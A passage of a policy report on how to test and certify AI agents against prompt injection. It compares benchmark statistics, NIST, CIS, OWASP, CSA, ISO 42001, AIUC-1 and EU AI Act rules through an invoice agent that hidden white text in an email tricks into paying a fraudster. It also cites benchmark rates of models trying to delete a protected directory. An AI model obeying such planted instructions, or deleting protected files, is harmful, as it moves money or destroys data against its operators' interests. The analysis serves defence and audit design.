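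A few successful attacks sharply increase the number of runs an assessor needs to certify a low success rate. Fable 5.1's score on the fixed benchmark comes from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.15%, which is too high to certify a rate below 0.1%. With five successful attacks, the assessor would need roughly 10,500 runs to certify that. Automated runs are cheap enough to make this practical, but skilled human attackers are too expensive.

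All of this assumes that assessors agree on what counts as a successful attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of injection attacks, 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to a language model judge, but 15.4% according to a set of fixed checks. Under a limit of 18%, the average model would have failed by the first measure and passed by the second. The gap can be much wider. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports that, averaged across 50 prompts, models tried to delete a protected directory, anything inside it or a folder containing it 12.9% of the time. A flag recorded during data collection puts the rate at 1.21%.

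### Attackers adapt and models change

Even 3,000 clean trials support a conclusion only about attacks like the ones tested. An assessor can't randomly sample next year's attacks the way a pollster samples voters, and attackers will deliberately look for whatever the assessor left out. CAISI's two figures show how much this can matter, since thousands more trials of the old attacks would have measured the 11% more precisely but would not have revealed the 81%.

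Updating a benchmark to keep up with attackers creates a different problem for a contract. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's figures, puts Opus 5 at 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The later results for Fable 5.1 put Opus 5 at 4.8%. Between the two results, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and began requiring its standard misuse filters in outside tests. A supplier with a 3% limit would have met it in July and breached it a few weeks later with the same model.

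More often, the model itself changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September. Fable 5.1 came out between the two, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That is four models from one company in less than sixteen weeks, and an annual certificate based on a test of the first would provide no evidence about the other three.

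An update can also improve the tested behaviour and worsen a related one. Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test that Anthropic reports, but it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model compared.

Assessors cannot always be sure which model they have tested. When Anthropic's filters block a request to Fable 5.1, the response comes from an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of the benchmark runs, although it made no difference to the success rate. Gray Swan, a specialist firm, also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. An auditor who tests agents twice a year could make the same mistake.

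In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it said supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. Continuous monitoring would suit behavioural tests better than an annual audit would. A company could run a few thousand automated attacks whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, and an assessor could check that it ran them and acted on the results. This control is auditable, but the assessor would be verifying that the company tests its agent, which is a weaker claim than that the agent resists attack.

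### Testing a rule outside the model

The invoice company could instead offer its customer a different promise: the payment service pays only accounts on an approved list. To test this, an assessor doesn't need to deceive the model at all. The assessor can send requests directly to the payment service, including the worst request that a completely compromised model could make, and see what happens:

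1. Request a payment to an account on the list. The service should make it.
2. Change one digit of the account number. The service should refuse.
3. Use the agent's login to add an account to the list. The system should refuse.
4. Search for any other route from the agent to the bank, such as an old password or a second payment tool. There should be none.

A handful of trials is enough here because the assessor can read the code, see that the decision depends on comparing the account number with the list, and then test the cases where programmers tend to make mistakes. Nobody can read a model's parameters in that way, so the assessor of a model has to count outcomes. As with the payment limit, replacing the model does not affect the result for the account check.

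The fourth check takes the most work and is the most likely to find a problem. Ordinary software also has bugs and forgotten back doors, but assessors have decades of practice looking for them.

Many commenters asked NIST for this kind of barrier. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from its decisions.

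The rule makes the agent less useful, though how much depends on the job. Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices a month, and 30 of them come from new suppliers or suppliers with new bank details. If a clerk takes ten minutes to confirm each one by telephone, the rule adds five hours of work a month and delays payment to 30 suppliers. Suppose also that attackers send 100 fraudulent invoices a month for $8,400 each, and the model falls for 0.1% of them. Without the rule, the company would lose an average of $840 a month. The rule is cheaper unless the clerk's time costs more than $168 an hour, and it still works if attackers find a method that fools the model 81% of the time.

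Invoices are a favourable case because a company pays mostly the same suppliers every month. An agent that researches new suppliers on the web is almost useless if it may open only approved sites, and a coding agent that may install only approved packages will stop whenever it needs a new one. For such work, an organisation may have to loosen the rule and rely more on the model's own resistance to attack. Safeguards around the model also have drawbacks. In about half of the coding runs on Gray Swan's benchmark, the filters handed Fable 5.1's work to the older model.

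Behavioural tests remain useful for attacks that the list does not prevent, such as duplicate payments. They also help in choosing between models, because the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 1% for one model and 53% for another.

### What NIST's new taxonomy adds

Test results would be easier to compare if testers used the same terms. NIST's draft taxonomy of 9 November, SP 2400-102, is meant to supply them and is open for comment until 18 December. Hamin and four co-authors wrote it, drawn from NIST, the UK AI Security Institute, Northeastern University and the company ElevenLabs. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to limit attacks and manage their consequences, and includes a glossary.

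The previous edition appeared in March 2025. According to NIST, the new one concentrates on attacks on agents and defences against them. It indexes those attacks, so a test report and an SP 800-53 overlay could cite the same entry for a particular attack.

The categories for an attacker's knowledge and capabilities may be the most useful to an assessor. Participants in Gray Swan's competition could read the agent's conversation, and Shade trained on the test scenarios. A real fraudster usually has neither advantage. A reader who sees only "9%" in one report and "0.3%" in another cannot tell how much the attackers differed in what they knew and could do.

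Agreeing on terms is difficult. The first version of the networking company Cisco's own taxonomy listed prompt injection and jailbreaks under separate headings. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the second version merges them because five researchers asked to classify the hardest attacks would probably give different answers.

Even if everyone adopted NIST's terms, an assessor could not mark an agent "satisfied" or "other than satisfied" against a taxonomy. An assessor can use it to name the attack and describe the attacker, but a test also needs the exact model version and settings, the number of attempts, a definition of success, a maximum success rate, and a list of changes that void the result. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later standards and practice guides, which could specify these things. Until one does, the customer and the invoice company would have to write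 them into the contract.

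## Industry control lists and certificates

A customer and the invoice company could cite several documents from private bodies instead of writing their contract terms from scratch. OWASP (2025), a non-profit community of software security specialists, released a list of agent risks on 10 December. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), another non-profit, published a guide to securing agents in April 2026, and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, updated its catalogue of AI controls in June. NIST has yet to draft its overlay for agents. Companies can also buy a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI, or a startup's AIUC-1 certificate, which covers the agent itself.

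### Two CIS safeguards, extended to agents

The CIS Controls are 18 prioritised controls, divided into smaller safeguards. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) keeps the same controls and explains how the version 8.1 safeguards apply to systems that plan, call tools and act. CIS wrote it with Astrix Security and Cequence Security. CIS (2026) released it with guides for language models and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

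Safeguard 1.1 requires a company to keep a detailed inventory of its assets, which traditionally meant equipment such as laptops and servers. An agent is easy to leave out because it may be a few files on an employee's laptop or an account with an outside provider. Sander (2026), in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, recommends starting with an inventory of models, agents, MCP software and the credentials that connect them, since a company can't secure what it doesn't know exists. Sander works for Astrix, the guide's principal author. The entry for the invoice agent might list its model version, mailbox login, purchase-order permission and payment tool.

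Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* matches Microsoft's own toolkit to the safeguards. Under this mapping, a program meets safeguard 1.1 by scanning running processes, settings files and code repositories for unregistered agents. An assessor could run a similar scan and compare the results with the inventory. Scanning would not have stopped the $8,400 payment, because the company in that case already knew about its agent. It would help much more with an assistant that an employee had quietly connected to the mailbox under a personal login.

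Safeguard 2.5 requires an allowlist of authorised software, so that a computer blocks any program not on the list. An agent needs such a list for its tools as well. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* gives the guide's main requirements, which include "strict tool allowlisting", access controls on every tool call and mandatory human approval for high-impact actions. The software around the model would then block calls to unlisted tools, even if an email contained instructions to use them, and an assessor could test this in minutes. But an allowlist wouldn't have stopped the invoice fraud, which used only the mailbox, the purchase-order lookup and the payment tool, all of which the agent's list would have to include. A list that records only tool names would also still allow a tool whose maker had secretly changed it, which Sander calls "rug-pull behavior".

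The guide recommends a better defense against the fraud than the allowlist. CIS encourages guardrails that evaluate every proposed action deterministically before the agent carries it out, and Sander states the rule as "Model output is never an authorization signal." Under that rule, the payment tool would not accept an account number merely because the model had put it in a request. The advice isn't new, but CIS has attached it to controls that many companies already use.

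CIS and Sander also suggest how to handle the agent's notes, which fit neither of SP 800-53's categories, configuration and data. Under the guides, the agent's standing instructions need the same change control as any other setting, while its memory is a sensitive asset that the company must validate before use. The agent could then write notes freely. When it next tried to pay the account number from the white text, ordinary software would check the number against the supplier file and find no match.

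In July, CIS (2026) added a spreadsheet for version 8.1.2 of the Controls. A company can use it to record which safeguards it has put in place for its agents. The guide and the spreadsheet are voluntary.

### One OWASP risk and its remedies

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists risks, with advice on mitigating each one. It covers attacks on an agent's goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and poisoned memory. In August, OWASP's page for the list still showed the December 2025 edition.

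The first entry, ASI01, is Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker alters an agent's goals, instructions or decisions, perhaps through a document or an email. Velida's *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents* quotes OWASP's mitigations and applies them to a chat agent that answers questions about fitness data. The table applies six of them to the invoice agent.

| OWASP's advice | For the invoice agent | Would it have stopped the $8,400 payment? |
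|---|---|---|
| Treat all natural-language input as untrusted and filter it | Scan emails for hidden text and known attack phrases | Perhaps, but a visible sentence about a new bank would probably pass |
| Enforce least privilege and require human approval for high-impact actions | A clerk confirms new bank details | Yes, if the company counts a new account as high-impact |
| Lock the agent's standing instructions | Only an administrator can edit them | No, because the attacker never edited them |
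| Check before high-impact actions that they fit the original task | Compare each payment with the job of paying invoices | No, unless the check includes the account number |
| Log activity and alert on unusual behaviour | Watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order | No, because an honest invoice produces the same sequence |
| Attack the agent periodically in tests | Send it hostile emails | Only if the company fixed what the tests found |

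Much of this advice depends on a hijacked agent visibly changing course, but the invoice agent is still paying an invoice that matches a real order from a real supplier, and only the account number is wrong. OWASP also suggests that developers consider an "intent capsule", a signed envelope that ties the agent's goal and constraints to each cycle of its work. Like a payment token, the capsule would help only if its constraints specified the payee's account.

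Velida gets most of the fitness agent's protection from limits on its tools. They can read data but not change it, they reject anything that isn't a valid date, and they return at most 50 records at a time. A hijacked model could still give bad health advice, but it couldn't delete anything. The invoice agent has to move money, so it can't be limited to read-only tools, and the second row of the table matters most for it.

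That row would be hard to audit as OWASP wrote it, because a company could decide that no payment under $10,000 is high-impact. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI assessments, has turned the ten risks into 41 controls with pass-or-fail tests, four of them for goal hijack. This makes the list auditable, but whoever writes the tests decides how strict they are. Alongside the list, OWASP launched an "Agentic Adoption Challenge", which offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice, so it will also have to decide how strict to be.

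A contract that cites the list should also state the edition. OWASP's advice on untrusted input refers to an entry in the 2025 edition of its older list for language models, but a 2026 edition came out in the summer.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

Version 1.1 of the CSA's AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, four more objectives than the 2025 version (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). It comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions and guidance for auditors. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes their inclusion as at least as important as the extra controls.

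The matrix has no domain for agents. Its one entirely AI-specific domain, Model Security, has 13 controls for threats such as poisoned models and stolen model weights. AIS-15, a control on prompt injection, is under application security. Bregkou mainly points to a new mapping between the matrix and AIUC-1 as the way to deal with the spread of agents. The matrix also divides its implementation guidance among five roles, including the model provider, application provider and customer, which could help the invoice company and its suppliers agree beforehand who must do what.

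Bregkou reports that ISO 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, or 59%, while AIUC-1 fully covers 70, or 28%. These percentages do not measure how much protection each standard gives. ISO 42001 has only 38 reference controls of its own, so its broad statements must often count as covering several detailed ones. AIUC-1 has no equivalent for 104 of the controls. Most of these gaps are deliberate, since 97 concern subjects such as physical security or staffing, which AIUC-1 leaves to other standards. The other seven concern AI, and one of them is the control on prompt injection.

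That last gap is odd in a standard for agents. The most likely explanation is that AIUC-1 requires companies to test for prompt injection but doesn't specify a particular defence. Even so, Bregkou gives AIUC-1 the same four stars for alignment as ISO 42001. Sensiba, an audit firm, says the CSA helped develop AIUC-1, so the rating isn't independent.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* gives auditors questions to ask and records to look for. It tells them to look for evidence of attack tests by independent specialists and to confirm that an independent audit takes place at least every 12 months. One control also calls for audits after significant changes. If a new model version counts as a significant change, a company that always used Anthropic's newest model would have needed several audits since July.

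A company can enter the CSA's STAR for AI programme at two levels. At Level 1 it fills in the questionnaire itself and submits the answers to a registry. At Level 2 an outside auditor certifies it. A supplier could truthfully tell the invoice company that it is "in the STAR registry" even if nobody else has checked its answers.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which a company governs its use of AI. Gierl (2026), in *ISO 42001*, explains that Clauses 4 to 10 are mandatory and follow the same plan-do-check-act cycle as other ISO management standards:

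- **Clause 4, context:** decide what the system covers and whether the company makes, provides or uses AI.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** adopt an AI policy with top management's signature.
- **Clause 6, planning:** assess the risks, decide how to treat them and assess the AI's impact on people.
- **Clause 7, support:** provide resources, trained staff and documents.
- **Clause 8, operation:** carry out the plans and keep records.
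- **Clause 9, evaluation:** monitor performance, run internal audits and report to management.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** correct failures.

Annex A of ISO 42001 adds 38 reference controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and human oversight. A company selects those that apply and justifies every exclusion in a statement of applicability, which the auditor normally reads first. However, Matt Davies of the software company SureCloud writes in *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* that he regularly sees a strong AI policy alongside "half of Annex A marked 'not applicable'" with no evidence.

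ISO writes the standard, but certification bodies issue the certificates. A separate accreditation body checks that each certification body is competent, so the auditor answers to someone other than ISO and the paying client.

The invoice company could earn this certificate honestly and still lose the money:

1. It includes the accounts agent in the scope of its management system.
2. Its risk assessment lists fraudulent emails. The finance director notes the $10,000 limit and accepts the remaining risk.
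3. Its statement of applicability includes human oversight and excludes the controls on training models, because the company buys its model.
4. A trained clerk reviews 20 of the agent's payments every Friday and keeps a record.
5. Managers receive a monthly report on how many invoices the agent paid on time.
6. The auditor reads the documents, interviews the clerk and finds that the records match the procedures. The company gets its certificate.
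7. The email with the white text arrives on a Monday. By Friday the $8,400 has gone, and the payment may not even be in the clerk's sample.

No clause required the company to have a payment tool that rejects unknown accounts, and the auditor never sent the agent a hostile email. A demanding auditor might question step 2, but the standard lets the company decide what risk is acceptable. The company's declared role also affects which risks it considers. Gierl lists "adversarial inputs" among the risks for providers and developers, but advises users to concentrate on relying too much on AI, discriminatory outcomes and opaque suppliers. A company that declared itself only a user could follow that advice and never consider prompt injection.

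The certificate still has some value. Gierl says a policy on human oversight isn't enough for auditors, who also want logs, records of escalated cases and proof that staff know how to override the AI. After the fraud, Clause 10 would require the company to find and correct the cause, and a later audit could check that it had. The same email should then be less likely to deceive the company again, even though certification may not have made it any harder to deceive the first time.

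ISO and IEC's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has defined "AI agent" since 2022, but broadly enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. In June, Advai (2025), a company that tests AI, listed a specification on red teaming (simulated attacks), TS 42119-7, among the ISO and IEC projects under way. A common test method would fill a larger gap than another definition. The European standards that companies may use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act are a separate project.

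### AIUC-1 and testing the agent itself

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that AIUC-1 is positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is an audit report that software buyers often request from suppliers. Unlike SOC 2, AIUC-1 covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents.

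Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* quotes many of them. For example, third parties must test at least every three months whether the agent produces harmful or out-of-scope output, and the company must keep logs of the agent's actions. A company that already has AI governance in place may get the certificate in five to ten weeks.

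An AIUC-1 audit also examines the product more closely than an ISO 42001 audit does. Sensiba says the auditor reviews production code, settings and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before it can pass.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | A company's management of AI | A particular agent |
| Who writes it | Two international standards bodies | One startup |
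| Attack tests | The company chooses how to test | Before certification, then at least quarterly |
| Who audits | Certification bodies | Audit firms, while AIUC runs the technical tests |
| Who accredits the auditors | Independent accreditation bodies | AIUC |

Schellman was the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1. Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the part of the audit that covers policies and operational controls. Sensiba says that more than 250 security leaders from large companies back the standard, but this figure does not show how many companies are certified. Zeltser thinks AIUC-1 is only beginning to earn credibility.

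If the invoice company had bought its agent from a vendor with this certificate, the testers would have attacked the agent using the model and tools the vendor submitted. The company would then have connected its own mailbox, supplier file and payment tool. The agent might have resisted every hostile prompt in the test and still have no protection if a later one succeeded, because nobody had checked whether the company's payment tool accepts unknown accounts.

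Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product counts as one and which tools and data flows the audit covers. Every audit needs a defined scope, and Sensiba begins by agreeing on one with the client. The danger is that a buyer sees the certificate and never asks what the audit covered. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined, and to treat a vague description such as "the agent" as a bad sign.

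A vendor may also be able to meet two of the requirements with a document alone, because under them companies must "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse and against use of the agent for cyberattacks. Zeltser therefore recommends looking closely at the testing behind the safety and society requirements.

The certificate also goes out of date. At best, it proves that one agent, with certain tools, met one edition of the standard at the time of the annual audit. A buyer who wants to know about the current version has to request the latest quarterly test, and even that has the usual limits of attack testing.

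### Arguments for and against private standards

Private standards change quickly. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, which is closer to the pace of new models than anything NIST has managed. As a result, two certificates from the same year may be based on different requirements. The CSA's June mapping uses AIUC-1's second-quarter edition, so the mapping was due for revision almost immediately.

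Industry control lists and certificates are also more specific about agents. CIS has rules for tools and memory, and AIUC-1 sets a testing interval, while NIST's only draft entries for AI so far cover systems that make predictions. Critics of prescriptive rules told NIST that such detail would soon be obsolete, but that matters less when the organization that writes the rules can correct a mistake within months.

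Supporters also expect contracts and insurance to take the place of a regulator. A customer can refuse to buy from a vendor that has no certificate, and Zeltser considers buyers' demand the clearest reason to get one. An insurer can charge more for an agent that does badly in tests. Insurance probably has little influence on small frauds, because an $8,400 loss may fall below the policyholder's deductible. Insurance would matter more to a vendor whose agent made the same mistake at 500 customers.

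The most common objection is that vendors write the rules. Astrix wrote most of the CIS agent guide and sells protection for the keys and accounts that agents use. Sander identifies those credentials as the place where "agent risk becomes enterprise risk". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates tool misuse with an invoice agent that an attacker tricks into emailing out sensitive documents, and says the company's products address all ten risks. Microsoft scored its own toolkit and found that the toolkit fully addressed 28 of the 42 CIS safeguards Microsoft considered relevant.

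Microsoft also reported four gaps and told users to have qualified auditors make their own assessment. OWASP's list drew on more than 100 contributors, and its review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Apostol Vassilev, who presented NIST's overlay project, called the list "technically sound". Philanthropic money is available too, and the Cloud Security Alliance is using support from Coefficient Giving to extend its matrix to cover loss of human oversight. Vendors' influence probably shows more in what these documents emphasise than in outright bad advice. For example, a company that protects credentials is unlikely to publish a guide telling a business to remove the payment tool.

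AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict at every step, and compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Vendors also choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business.

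AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This argument is good if AIUC insures most of those agents and keeps a large share of the risk. If most vendors buy only the certificate, AIUC collects the fee while others bear the losses. AIUC could let buyers judge which is the case by publishing the number of certificates, the share with insurance and the claims paid. A simpler remedy would be for an independent body to accredit the auditors, as happens with ISO 42001.

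No public authority penalises a company for failing to meet any of these documents. A vendor that fails may lose its certificate, and a customer whose contract requires the certificate can end the contract or claim damages. These remedies may be enough for the invoice company and its agent's vendor, since they can write the scope, the edition and the test interval into their agreement. They don't help the supplier whose $8,400 went to a stranger, because the supplier has no contract with the agent's vendor and had no say in what the auditor tested.

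## The EU AI Act's standards and Singapore's framework for agents

Unlike the industry lists, the EU's AI Act carries fines, but its drafters didn't have agents in mind. The appliedAI Institute notes that the European Commission's 2021 proposal didn't mention generative AI, and that lawmakers took up general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. Singapore's government, by contrast, wrote a framework specifically for agents, but companies don't have to follow it.

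### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure that some others are AI, and leaves the rest unregulated. Most of the high-risk requirements apply to the provider, the firm that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. Fewer apply to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

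Three requirements matter most for agents. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee it, which includes overriding or stopping it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An engineer can't build to the word "appropriate" and an assessor can't test it, so the Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which come about as follows:

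1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, to write a standard for a particular requirement.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft.
3. The national bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft in an "enquiry". Normally the members then vote on a final text.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks that it reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
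6. From then on, authorities presume that a high-risk system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

The last step is the "presumption of conformity", under which a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. A provider may satisfy the Act in some other way, but it then has to show that its own method is good enough. Under the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption extends only to requirements that the standard covers, so a provider that follows a standard on logging is not presumed to meet the requirements on cybersecurity.

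The Act in effect fines failure to achieve outcomes nearly as broad as those in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and offers more detailed rules as the safe way to achieve them. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum fine for prohibited practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 99 of the Act sets a lower maximum of €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk or transparency duties. In each case the larger figure applies, except to small and medium-sized firms, which face the smaller one.

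No authority can yet impose those fines for breaches of Articles 12, 14 or 15. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, to 2 August 2028.

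CEN and CENELEC have also tried to work faster. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary measure" that lets them skip the final vote when the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, so a standard might be published with nothing on agents' tools even if a reviewer had noticed the gap. Outsiders also have trouble following the process. On 27 November, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards are written more openly, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

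### Is the invoice agent high-risk?

The European Commission says on its AI Act help service page *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* that agents aren't a separate category, but that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover" them. An agent "typically" counts as an AI system. The Commission adds that it can hardly be more precise, because the law doesn't define "AI agent".

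Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, was not satisfied with the Commission's early answers. In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Lagodinsky had warned that the definition might miss agents' autonomous actions. The definition covers machines that infer from their input how to generate outputs, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". The worry seems small for the invoice agent, because its model outputs a decision that moves money.

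The next test is whether the AI system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain the two ways a system can qualify. The first covers products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, and the AI systems that serve as their safety components. The second covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

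Paying suppliers' invoices belongs to neither group. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, confirms that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the uses listed there. An agent sold only for processing invoices is therefore not high-risk, and Articles 12, 14 and 15 do not apply to it.

The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose and hardly at all by what they have permission to do, which is strange from a security engineer's point of view. A program that can only rank job applicants is usually high-risk, while an agent with access to the company's bank account is not. The Commission explains that the high-risk category covers significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the theft of $8,400 from a company doesn't fit easily under any of these.

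Leaving invoice agents out is defensible. Mills cites a Commission estimate that compliance costs between €23,850 and €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Even the lower figure is more than the invoice company would lose to fraud in two years at the $840 a month estimated earlier. A company also has good reason to protect its own money without a fundamental rights law requiring it to.

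### How the answer could change

The vendor's sales material might be enough to make the agent high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a system presented as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk if its materials do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them. An agent offered for "any office task" would probably be high-risk, because office tasks include sorting job applications.

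Two companies could therefore use identical software to pay invoices, but only one would have to meet the high-risk duties. This distinction makes sense for protecting job applicants, but the fraudulent email works equally well on both copies. Such differences are more common with agents because vendors sell them largely on their flexibility.

The company could also make an agent high-risk by changing its purpose. Suppose it buys an invoice agent, then uses it to judge which self-employed customers deserve credit. Under Article 25, a firm that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists creating an agent as one way a firm that developed no AI of its own can become a provider. An accounts manager could repurpose the invoice agent in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions, probably without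 consulting a lawyer.

Splitting the work between agents doesn't avoid the high-risk duties. According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines call for complex and agentic systems to be assessed as a whole. If one agent collected applicants' CVs and another ranked them, the pair would be a single high-risk system. The reading agent and the payment agent would still not be high-risk, since their joint purpose is to pay invoices.

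Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, another law firm's analysis, argues that agents are more likely than earlier systems to trigger the Act's main requirements, and that compliance becomes harder once a system acts instead of just responding. The rule on intended purpose supports this, because a provider has to describe an agent's uses before selling it, but the agent picks its own steps and its user can give it a new task in one sentence.

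The draft guidelines, written before the Omnibus took effect, say the Act covers high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly. If a new model counts as a significant change, few agents will stay exempt for long, because vendors replace models every few months.

All of this could still change, because the guidelines won't be binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, but it would have trouble adding invoice payments without first showing a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

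### What still applies to an ordinary invoice agent

Outside the high-risk category, the company has few duties under the Act. Steptoe's *AI Agents* describes agents as subject to overlapping legal instruments, including the Act's bans, transparency rules and high-risk requirements. Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) notes that the core transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026 for all systems within their scope. If the agent emails suppliers, its vendor may have to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, but this does not prevent a supplier or a fraudster from replying.

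The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, but they don't determine which bank accounts the agent may pay. Contract, negligence and data protection law still apply.

### If the agent were high-risk

Suppose the company bought the "any office task" agent and uses it only for invoices. From December 2027, the agent's vendor would have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

Article 15 of the Act requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The white text in the fraudulent email was such an attempt. Of the rules examined so far, this is the nearest to a binding duty to resist indirect prompt injection, but the Act doesn't say how much resistance is enough.

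Article 14 would help less. It requires a design that lets people intervene, but a clerk with a stop button would have had no reason to press it because the invoice looked normal. Under Article 12 the agent would record events, but whether the record included the email's full text would depend on the vendor and on a standard that doesn't exist yet.

The table shows the state of the standards, based on the Luxembourg government's July data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) and the October update from European Parliament Research.

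| Standard | Subject | State | Gives a presumption of conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited in October | Yes, for quality management |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft | No |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything." That is an overstatement, because EN 18286, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers a firm's management procedures and does not address whether its agent obeys instructions hidden in white text.

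The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is much more relevant. It went out for comment in May and defines indirect prompt injection, but its contents list has no heading for agents or tools. Its clause on threats to generative AI is about a page long at most, while data poisoning and model poisoning each get separate rules on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks.

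The draft's definition of data poisoning includes poisoning of data that a system uses or retrieves while running, so the false bank details saved in the agent's notes should qualify. The vendor would then have to consider how to detect and remove such entries. NIST's catalogue has nothing that addresses this problem as directly.

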